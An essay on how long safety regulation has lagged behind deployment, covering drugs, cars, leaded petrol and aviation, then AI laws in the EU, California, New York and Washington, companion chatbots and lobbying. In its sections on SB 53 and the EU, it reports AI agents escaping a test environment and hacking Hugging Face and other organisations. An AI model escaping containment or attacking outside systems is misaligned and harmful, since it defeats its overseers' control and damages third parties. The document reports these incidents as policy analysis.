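Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it works only if three assumptions are true. The lead has to last, safety rules have to slow companies enough to matter, and being first has to add more security than weaker safeguards take away.

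On the first assumption, Abiri points out that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers, fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI. However, the comparison ends in early 2025, and users' preferences may not reflect how the models differ on harder tasks. In late 2026 the best openly released models were Chinese, but still some months behind the leading American ones.

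A lead of a few months supports Abiri's argument if nothing decisive can happen in that time. If recursive self-improvement lets the leader pull away, even a short lead could matter a great deal. A six-month safety review could also use up all of that lead.

Abiri's evidence on the second assumption is mixed. Authorisation times fell by 40% for financial firms in Britain's "regulatory sandbox", where they test new products under supervision. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed and funded the process. Both examples compare better regulation with worse, so they don't show how fast companies would move with none. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main catalyst for growth, but the survey was about digital assets, not AI.

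China's example complicates the arguments on both sides. Abiri reports that China's Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months during a compulsory security assessment, so China is not the unregulated rival some lobbyists describe. But six months is a long delay if, as McGuire's sources found, the capabilities of leading models double about every four months. Some of the delay may have occurred because the procedure was new. Abiri adds that most leading Chinese models cleared a later filing process within weeks.

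Abiri also cites a review of research on environmental rules, which concludes that the rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. This claim is more modest than Abiri's and easier to defend. A well-designed rule need not cripple an industry, though complying with it may still take time and money.

Abiri supports the third assumption with argument more than measurement. Abiri argues that weak safeguards would make it easier for a country's enemies to obtain tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would increase the chance that people lose control of very advanced AI. How far this is true depends on the rule. Requiring companies to protect their models from theft would probably help a country in a race, but a one-year ban on new releases might not.

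### Medicines, cars and leaded petrol

Americans were buying large quantities of patent medicines by the late nineteenth century. A federal law of 1906 dealt with adulterated and mislabelled drugs but did not require safety testing. By the 1930s the FDA had a collection of dangerous products that companies could still sell legally. FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history, mentions a radium tonic that slowly killed its users and an eyelash dye that blinded a woman. A bill to replace the 1906 law spent five years in Congress.

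In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections. Its chief chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company tested the flavour, appearance and fragrance of its "Elixir Sulfanilamide" but not its toxicity. The first shipments left in early September. By October 11 doctors in Oklahoma were reporting deaths, and more than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

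Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the remaining bottles. With help from other officials, they recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons. The agency could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA could not legally have seized it.

Ballentine notes that medical journals had reported before these deaths that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys, and that a few simple animal tests would have exposed the danger. But the law did not require the company to check that the drug was safe, and its owner said afterwards, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part." President Roosevelt signed the new law on June 25, 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths. It required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe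 before selling it.

Thalidomide tested that law. The sedative, which many women took for morning sickness, was already on sale in dozens of countries when an American company applied to sell it in the United States. FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* describes how Kelsey, a medical officer new to the agency, resisted constant pressure from the company and refused to approve the drug without better evidence. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked it to severe limb deformities. According to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, thalidomide has caused more than ten thousand birth defects worldwide.

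The protection was incomplete, because the 1938 law left drug trials almost unregulated. About 20,000 American patients took thalidomide in what the company presented as a trial. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* reports that the company had sent the drug to 1,200 doctors without the agency's knowledge, and that 17 deformed babies were born in the United States. Still, a rule that Congress had passed after an earlier disaster kept the drug off the American market.

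Thalidomide also led to a new law, which covered more than the danger the drug had revealed. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on high drug prices and misleading advertisements since 1959. After the news from Europe, Congress unanimously passed an expanded version of his bill in October 1962. The law required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. It also ended a rule that had let a company sell a drug if the FDA failed to object within 60 days.

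Cars took longer. Most American families owned one by the end of the 1920s, and in the 1930s the Detroit surgeon Claire Straith was treating people whose faces had struck dashboards and urging manufacturers to add padding. But manufacturers and safety campaigners mostly blamed drivers. Engineers also needed time to learn how crashes injure people, and systematic research began only in the 1940s and 1950s. Ford advertised seat belts and padded dashboards for its 1956 models, and many people in the industry concluded from the results that safety did not sell.

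In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of neglecting known dangers. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that September, and the first federal standards for new cars took effect in 1968.

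Deaths per 100 million miles of driving fell from about 5.5 in 1966 to 3.3 in 1980. This fits the claim that harm falls once rules are in force, but the rate had already fallen from about 24 in the early 1920s without federal standards. Better roads, better medical care and more experienced drivers probably also explain part of the fall after 1966.

Leaded petrol is the clearest case of industry influence. In 1923 General Motors began selling petrol with tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops engines from knocking. Five workers at a New Jersey refinery died in October 1924 after exposure to the additive. The US Surgeon General called a conference, and sales stopped for a time. In 1926 an expert committee found no good grounds for a ban but asked for further research. The industry paid for most of that research over the next four decades, and Robert Kehoe, the scientist who led it, maintained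 that ordinary exposure was harmless.

In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that people in industrial countries carried far more lead than was natural. The Environmental Protection Agency required filling stations to offer unleaded petrol from 1974. The industry challenged the agency's limits on lead in other petrol, but lost in 1976. By then car makers had a commercial reason to support the change, because lead ruins the catalytic converters they needed to meet new pollution limits. Between 1976 and 1980 the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third.

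These are approximate dates for each American case:

| Product | Wide deployment | Documented harm | Binding rule | First enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines without safety tests | Late 1800s | By the early 1930s | 1938 | 1938, through approvals |
| Cars without crash standards | 1920s | 1930s | 1968 | By 1970 |
| Leaded petrol | 1930s | 1924 | 1974–1979 | Late 1970s |

Each regulatory lag was about forty years or more, but the causes differed. With cars, real ignorance explains some of the delay. With lead, there was evidence of danger before most drivers had bought the product, and the industry's control of the research did much to prolong the doubt. With medicines, officials knew what was wrong years before Congress acted. The table also shows an advantage of requiring approval before sale. Companies must come to the regulator first, so it doesn't have to search for offenders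 and can begin enforcement almost as soon as the rule takes effect.

### Where rules came early

Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, when American airlines carried only about 6,000 passengers a year. Under the Act, the federal government licensed pilots and certified aircraft. Many early airmail pilots had already died in crashes, but the law still came decades before most Americans had flown. The industry's leaders had asked for regulation because they believed fear of crashes was keeping customers away.

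*Social Control of Technological Risks* suggests why precaution has worked in aviation even though rare accidents are hard to predict. Designs are highly standardised, competent organisations operate them, and engineers can add backup systems so that one fault does not bring down an aircraft. Strict safety rules also face no serious political opposition. An important reason is probably that very little of the harm from a crash is an externality, since a crash kills the airline's own customers, at once and in public, and investigators can usually find the cause.

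After Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978, airlines competed hard on price, but the government kept its safety rules and fatal accidents became even rarer.

Aviation is still subject to commercial pressure. Boeing developed its 737 MAX quickly in response to a new aircraft from Airbus, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Delegating this work gives the regulator access to the company's expertise but also makes regulatory capture easier.

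British rules on embryo research came after in vitro fertilisation, but well before scientists came near the limit the rules set. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978. In 1984 a government committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed a licensing authority and a ban on keeping human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing scheme in 1985, and Parliament made the 14-day limit law in 1990, 26 years before any scientist came close to reaching it.

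Embryo research had few companies behind it in the 1980s, and many scientists wanted regulation because they feared that Parliament would otherwise ban their work. It is therefore weak evidence about industries that compete for profit. Aviation is much stronger evidence because manufacturers and airlines competed for customers throughout. It refutes the claim that safeguards must always lag under capitalism. It does not refute the narrower claim that rules tend to come very late when harm is slow, hard to trace and borne by people who did not buy the product, as it was with leaded petrol.

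### Why drug makers can compete safely

Drug companies still race one another, and the first to sell a new kind of treatment can earn billions. But the FDA requires trials from every company, so none can win by skipping them. They compete to be the first to pass, unlike the two AI companies in the earlier example.

Drug approval may miss a rare side effect because a trial may include only a few thousand patients. Liability gives companies a reason to keep checking for harm after the sale. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes, and later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits. Drug companies also sell largely to informed buyers. Doctors choose most prescription drugs for their patients, and hospitals and insurers employ specialists who can read the evidence and refuse to pay for a poor product.

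All three protections can fail together. The FDA approved the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1995 with a label suggesting that its slow release might make abuse less likely. Its maker, Purdue Pharma, marketed it aggressively to doctors, many of whom believed that the risk of addiction was low. The FDA official who had overseen the review later took a job at Purdue. By the time an affiliate of the company pleaded guilty to misleading marketing in 2007, opioid addiction had become a national crisis.

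The FDA's method would also be harder to apply to a general-purpose technology. A company tests a drug for a particular disease and counts how many patients recover. An AI regulator would have to decide which of a model's thousands of uses to test, and customers might find new ones soon after approval.

### The case for waiting

A government that acts early may lock in the wrong rule. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals, a provision known as the Delaney Clause. At the time, scientists thought such substances were rare. According to Marchant and colleagues, later research suggested that at least half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. The agencies tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts held that only Congress could change the law, which it did not do until 1996.

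Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology*, gives this "near-permanence of regulation" as one reason to prefer soft law, meaning standards and codes of conduct that no court directly enforces. Soft law is quicker to write and easier to correct. Some of it is also enforced in other ways. Leading journals, for example, refuse to publish stem cell research that breaks agreed standards. But Marchant reports in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that about two-thirds of 634 soft-law programmes for AI had no public mechanism to ensure that their commitments were met. Marchant still supports soft law, arguing that waiting for legislation would be worse.

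Early rules may also protect established companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork over more sales. Abiri generally favours regulation but acknowledges that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, burdened small banks most. About 90% of them reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some kinds of loan. A large AI company might therefore welcome a rule that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

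Caution can also harm people, although they are harder to identify. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 drug law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year without making them noticeably more effective. The number of new drugs also fell in other countries in this period, so the law was probably not the only cause. But regulators have their own reasons to delay too long, because a death caused by an approved drug may lead to a new law, while a death that a drug still under review would have prevented seldom makes the news.

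Waiting is most defensible when a government can repair the damage later. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts the usual pattern of late but effective pollution control as a success only if nature does not collapse in the meantime. If a mistake could be irreversible, lawmakers may have to act on weaker evidence and accept that some of their rules will be wrong. They can limit the harm from those rules with a sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless legislators renew it, though this also gives an industry a fixed date to fight a rule that works.

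## AI rules dated against AI deployment

Cars had been in wide use in the United States for about forty years when the first federal safety standards took effect. The wait has been much shorter with AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by August 2025 companies selling such models in the European Union had legal duties. But AI improves much faster than cars did. When OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company in July 2026, California's new safety law did not cover the incident.

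Laws on frontier models mostly aim at disasters that have not happened. But American legislatures began regulating companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend, partner or fictional character, only after families had linked the chatbots to deaths.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. The draft regulated AI mainly by its use. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as sorting job applications, and left most others alone. A chatbot that can write poems, computer programs and letters has no single use, so legislators spent much of 2023 working out rules for general-purpose models.

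Companies lobbied over these rules. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to create an agency to license powerful models. A month later TIME reported that OpenAI had privately urged European officials not to class its general-purpose models as high-risk. In November France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties with a code of conduct. Two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, had pressed for lighter rules, and Mistral's advisers included a former French digital minister. The negotiators kept binding duties and reached a deal that December, so the lobbying probably did more to weaken the rules than to delay them.

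Under the final Act, the maker of a general-purpose model must document how the model works, summarise its training data and have a policy for obeying copyright law. Makers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious dangers, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Unlike drug companies, they do not need a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

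In 2026 legislators postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records its final vote on June 16, with 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The Council, which represents national governments, then gave its approval, which EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported on June 29. These are the dates as amended:

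| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | First bans, for example on social scoring |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties on makers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans on "nudifying" tools and on using AI to create child sexual abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring |
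| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The amendment delayed the rules for high-risk uses by 16 months and those for products by 12, partly because companies still lacked technical standards specifying how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's researchers have since updated, reports that the Commission requested these standards in May 2023. The two standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026.

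Commercial pressure also contributed to the postponement. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies publicly asked for a two-year pause. More than half the members of the committee writing the late standards worked for companies or consultancies, according to a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. But some critics who think the Act is too strict also disliked the postponement. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) complains that Brussels gained time without fixing what Raposo sees as excessive demands on high-risk systems.

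The timetable for the duties on general-purpose models did not change. OpenAI released ChatGPT 44 months before the Commission could enforce them. Legislators took the first 20 months to finish the law and bring it into force. The other 24 months, more than half of the lag, were a phase-in period they deliberately wrote into the law.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. But Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models has only 36 staff, while the FDA had 239 inspectors and chemists in 1937.

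The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, Euronews revealed an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked outside organisations (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The case may fail because lawyers dispute whether the Act applies (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and these agents got out during tests. By early December the AI Office had not announced a fine.

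### California and New York

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test their models, be able to shut them down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic obtained amendments and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

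Both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size instead of by how dangerously people used them. Companies and investors led the campaign against the bill, though Nancy Pelosi, several other Democrats in Congress, and some academic researchers also opposed it. Commercial pressure was probably a major reason for the veto.

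Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a milder law by Wiener, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large frontier AI companies to publish a safety framework that states which risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. They must follow that framework, publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about a millionth of Anthropic's valuation in its last private funding round.

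Most of SB 1047 would have applied from January 2025, so the veto delayed such rules by about a year. If capabilities doubled every four months, as McGuire's sources found, models became about eight times more capable in that year.

The veto also changed what the law requires. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. Some supporters of regulation had also limited what they asked for. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalled in a June 2026 essay that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had focused on measures such as transparency laws because few policymakers would then consider more and nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take.

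*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with many contributors, defends SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues described. Companies know the most about their models, so the law lets them design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the means to check it. The checking depends on a small group of experts, some of whom move between government and industry. Since finishing work on the report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives companies' incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

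SB 53 had its first big test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attack did not trigger the law's disclosure rules, and OpenAI made it public voluntarily.

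OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or under evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal would close the gap the attack revealed, but it would do little about other dangers inside a laboratory.

California meanwhile used older laws. It announced an investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 the state sued OpenAI under its unfair-competition law and a public nuisance provision from 1872. The suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling investigators (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). In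 a newsletter, Attorney General Rob Bonta said OpenAI had put "growth and speed ahead of safety" (quoted in The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). No court has ruled on these allegations. Prosecutors were able to sue within about four months of the attack because they did not have to wait for a new statute.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a watchdog, the Midas Project, separately accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without risk assessments it had committed to publishing. If the accusation is right, OpenAI may have broken SB 53's rule that a company must follow its own framework. By early December no court had imposed a penalty under SB 53.

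New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its original text, like SB 1047, would have prohibited the release of unreasonably dangerous models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing on changes that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to SB 53. Companies will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours starting January 1, 2027, so nobody has enforced the law yet. Ziosi notes that Illinois has adopted a similar framework.

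### Preemption, executive orders and the White House Accord

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models, and some of its members have tried to preempt state AI laws, meaning that a national law would stop states from making their own rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws. The Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. In December, supporters tried again and failed to attach preemption to a defence bill. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

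Companies have a reasonable argument for national rules, since they release the same model in every state and fifty different laws would cost small companies most. But the moratorium on state AI laws proposed in 2025 contained no federal safety rules to replace the state ones, so it would have lengthened the regulatory lag instead of simplifying the law.

In October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, President Biden issued an executive order that used a Korean War statute to require developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Presidents can issue and revoke such orders quickly, and Trump revoked this one on his first day back in office in January 2025.

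Trump's order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted compulsory tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request.

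Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argued in October that these steps amounted to licensing in practice, although the order had disclaimed any licensing requirement. The Anthropic case shows that a government can immediately stop the deployment of a valuable product. But it is a poor model for a safeguard, because a month before the end of the year companies and the public still had no published standard for deciding which models to hold back. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

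On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and prevent unintended hacking. An internal team should check these controls, an outside auditor should check them again, and an independent board committee should make sure the company fixes any problems.

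The Accord covers training, so it addresses accidents like the Hugging Face attack more directly than SB 53 does. But it creates no legal requirement, and Trump called it only "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the companies with accepting responsibility. The Accord left open the possibility of later laws.

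Of the six companies in the 2026 Accord, all but xAI had made similar promises in 2023. Seven companies made the first round of commitments that July, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced the second. Three years later, the federal government was still relying on companies to police themselves.

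Commercial pressure probably explains more of the delay in Washington than in Brussels or California, but it is hard to separate from other motives. Many officials sincerely believe that regulation would help China, and many Republicans oppose new regulation of any industry. The politics may change soon. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and that their leaders support AI legislation.

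### Companion chatbots

Character.AI opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left Google after it declined to release a chatbot they had built there. By March 2023, investors valued the company at $1 billion. Its users, many of them teenagers, talked for hours with characters from films and books or with ones other users had invented.

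Italy's data protection authority acted before any court or legislature did, though against another company. In February 2023 it ordered Replika, an older companion app, to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. The next month, a Belgian newspaper reported the suicide of a man who had spent weeks talking to a chatbot on the app Chai. The report was an early public warning that companion chatbots might be dangerous for people in distress.

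Two children died by suicide after using Character.AI: Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old girl in Colorado, in November 2023, and Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, in February 2024. Their families later alleged that the chatbots had encouraged emotional dependence and failed to respond properly when the children expressed suicidal thoughts. A suicide usually has several causes, and no jury has decided how much the product contributed to either death.

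Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024. The case received wide press coverage, and Character.AI announced new protections at almost the same time, including a pop-up message directing users to a suicide prevention line. In December, after two more families sued in Texas, the company introduced a separate model for teenagers. A lawsuit and the press thus produced the first important changes at Character.AI, before any judge had ruled against the company.

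The lawsuit relied on ordinary law about negligence and defective products. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of it continue and declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's words are constitutionally protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with families in four states. The settlements helped the families avoid years of litigation but left future courts without a ruling on who is responsible for what a chatbot tells a child.

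New York passed the first state law specifically on companion chatbots as part of its budget in May 2025. Since November 5, 2025, companies have had to detect and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and regularly remind users that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed on October 13, has similar requirements and applies from January 2026. Under the California law, a company that knows a user is a child must also suggest a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

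On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Technology companies had lobbied against the bill, and Newsom thought it might amount to a total ban for minors. Sixteen days later, Character.AI announced that it would stop letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. By then the company faced several lawsuits and a federal inquiry, and two senators had just proposed a national ban on AI companions for minors. Character.AI went further than SB 243 required, although outside pressure clearly influenced it.

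Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, as Futurism reported. In early December a buyer won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. That is about 3% of the company's former valuation, which shows how quickly a company can lose the assets it would use to compensate people. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to selling users' chats. Character.AI says the buyer will receive user data, except the accounts and data of users under 18.

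These are the four dates for each kind of AI. For frontier models, "documented harm" means the large-scale dangers that the laws address, not lesser problems such as false answers.

| Technology and place | Wide deployment | Documented harm | Binding rule | First enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, EU | Early 2023 | August 2025 | August 2025 | No fine by December 2026 |
| Frontier models, California | Early 2023 | August 2025 | January 2026 | No penalty under SB 53 by December 2026 |
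| Companion chatbots, New York and California | 2023 | March 2023 | November 2025 and January 2026 | No widely reported penalty under either law |

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Legislators in Brussels and Sacramento had started work well before that, so they did not wait for a disaster. For companion chatbots, the first warning came more than two years before a binding American rule. Much of that delay was probably due to ignorance, because the conversations were private and only the companies could examine them at scale. New York and California each passed a law within a year of the Florida lawsuit that made the danger public. Lobbying then affected the strictness of California's rules more than their timing.

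### What companies spend on AI law

OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted 648 companies that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 the year before. OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, though much of that concerned social media and other matters.

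Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta committed about $65 million to its own political funds, which support candidates friendly to the AI industry. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The two larger sums total more than nine times Anthropic's contribution, although Public First Action also has other donors.

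Companies that ask for regulation can have commercial motives too. In 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of frightening the public to capture its regulators. A rule that requires what Anthropic already does would cost it less than it would cost its rivals. But the rule would also protect Anthropic from losing customers to companies that take fewer precautions, which is the problem in the two-company example. A self-interested company can therefore support a law that benefits everyone, so legislators have to judge the law by its effects.

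Lobbying has not always succeeded. The Senate rejected the preemption moratorium almost unanimously, and SB 53 became law despite heavy opposition. Lobbyists seem to have been more successful at removing strong provisions than at stopping popular bills.

### Amodei's five principles and a proposed ban

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, sets out five principles for a federal law:

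1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would have to assess the dangers of their models. SB 53 already requires some of this.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Companies would have to test their models and submit to audits.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside assessors would have continuing, employee-like access inside AI companies.
4. **Speed limits.** A company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, to prevent full recursive self-improvement.
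5. **Pacing.** The law would deliberately limit how fast AI capabilities advance.

The first three would strengthen existing laws. The other two would go much further by regulating the speed of research as well as the safety of each model. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, much longer than the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. Anthropic would fall behind competitors if it waited alone, so it has a reason to want the same limit for everyone.

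A waiting period would be hard to enforce. AI already writes much of the code at frontier companies, so inspectors would need to distinguish ordinary help from a model's contribution to its successor. The rule might also favour the leading companies, since rivals catching up would have to wait too. And it would bind foreign competitors only if their governments agreed to a similar rule.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they had followed the regulations. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". If he is right, making every company match Anthropic would still leave the public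 in danger.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a more drastic law in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that banning these traits would make some existing AI illegal. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay benefits such as new medicines.

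The two proposals depend on different judgements about whether companies can learn to build such systems safely. If careful testing can make the danger very small, as Amodei believes, a slower race could secure most of the benefits. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, testing each new model for longer would only postpone the danger, which would strengthen the case for a ban. A ban would need international agreement even more than a speed limit would, because a country that stopped completely would soon fall behind.

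### Where governments acted fast

Italy's data protection authority used existing privacy law to block ChatGPT on March 31, 2023, four months after its release. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check. The authority forced these changes before the European Union had agreed on its AI Act.

China also moved quickly, and its rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. Companies had to pass a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public, so the binding rule came before Chinese chatbots were widely deployed. China has competing private AI companies, so its rules are evidence that competition does not always prevent early regulation. But the rules also enforce political censorship, and the government has powers over companies that a democracy would not want.

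Even Congress has acted quickly on a narrow problem. The House passed the Take It Down Act 409 to 2 about ten months after senators first introduced it, and Trump signed it in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, websites have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The victims were easy to identify, and few companies wanted to defend the practice in public.

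The European ban on nudifying tools came years after the tools first drew wide attention. One such app attracted international attention in 2019, and the next year researchers found that a service on Telegram had made fake nude images of more than 100,000 women. Legislators added the ban to the Digital Omnibus only after users of xAI's chatbot Grok had produced large numbers of sexualised images in the winter of 2025–26. The ban took effect less than a year after that scandal.

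## Companies' safety promises under competitive pressure

Until August 2025, frontier AI companies in Europe and the United States worked mostly under rules they had written themselves. Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later. Both companies have since changed these documents to let themselves continue if a rival does. But in 2026 they also delayed training new models and published figures that could help their competitors.

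### What a safety framework promises

Most safety frameworks consist of conditional promises. The company promises that if tests show a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with little training make a biological weapon, it will add certain safeguards before it releases the model or trains a stronger one. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against theft and misuse, because its tests could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for biological weapons.

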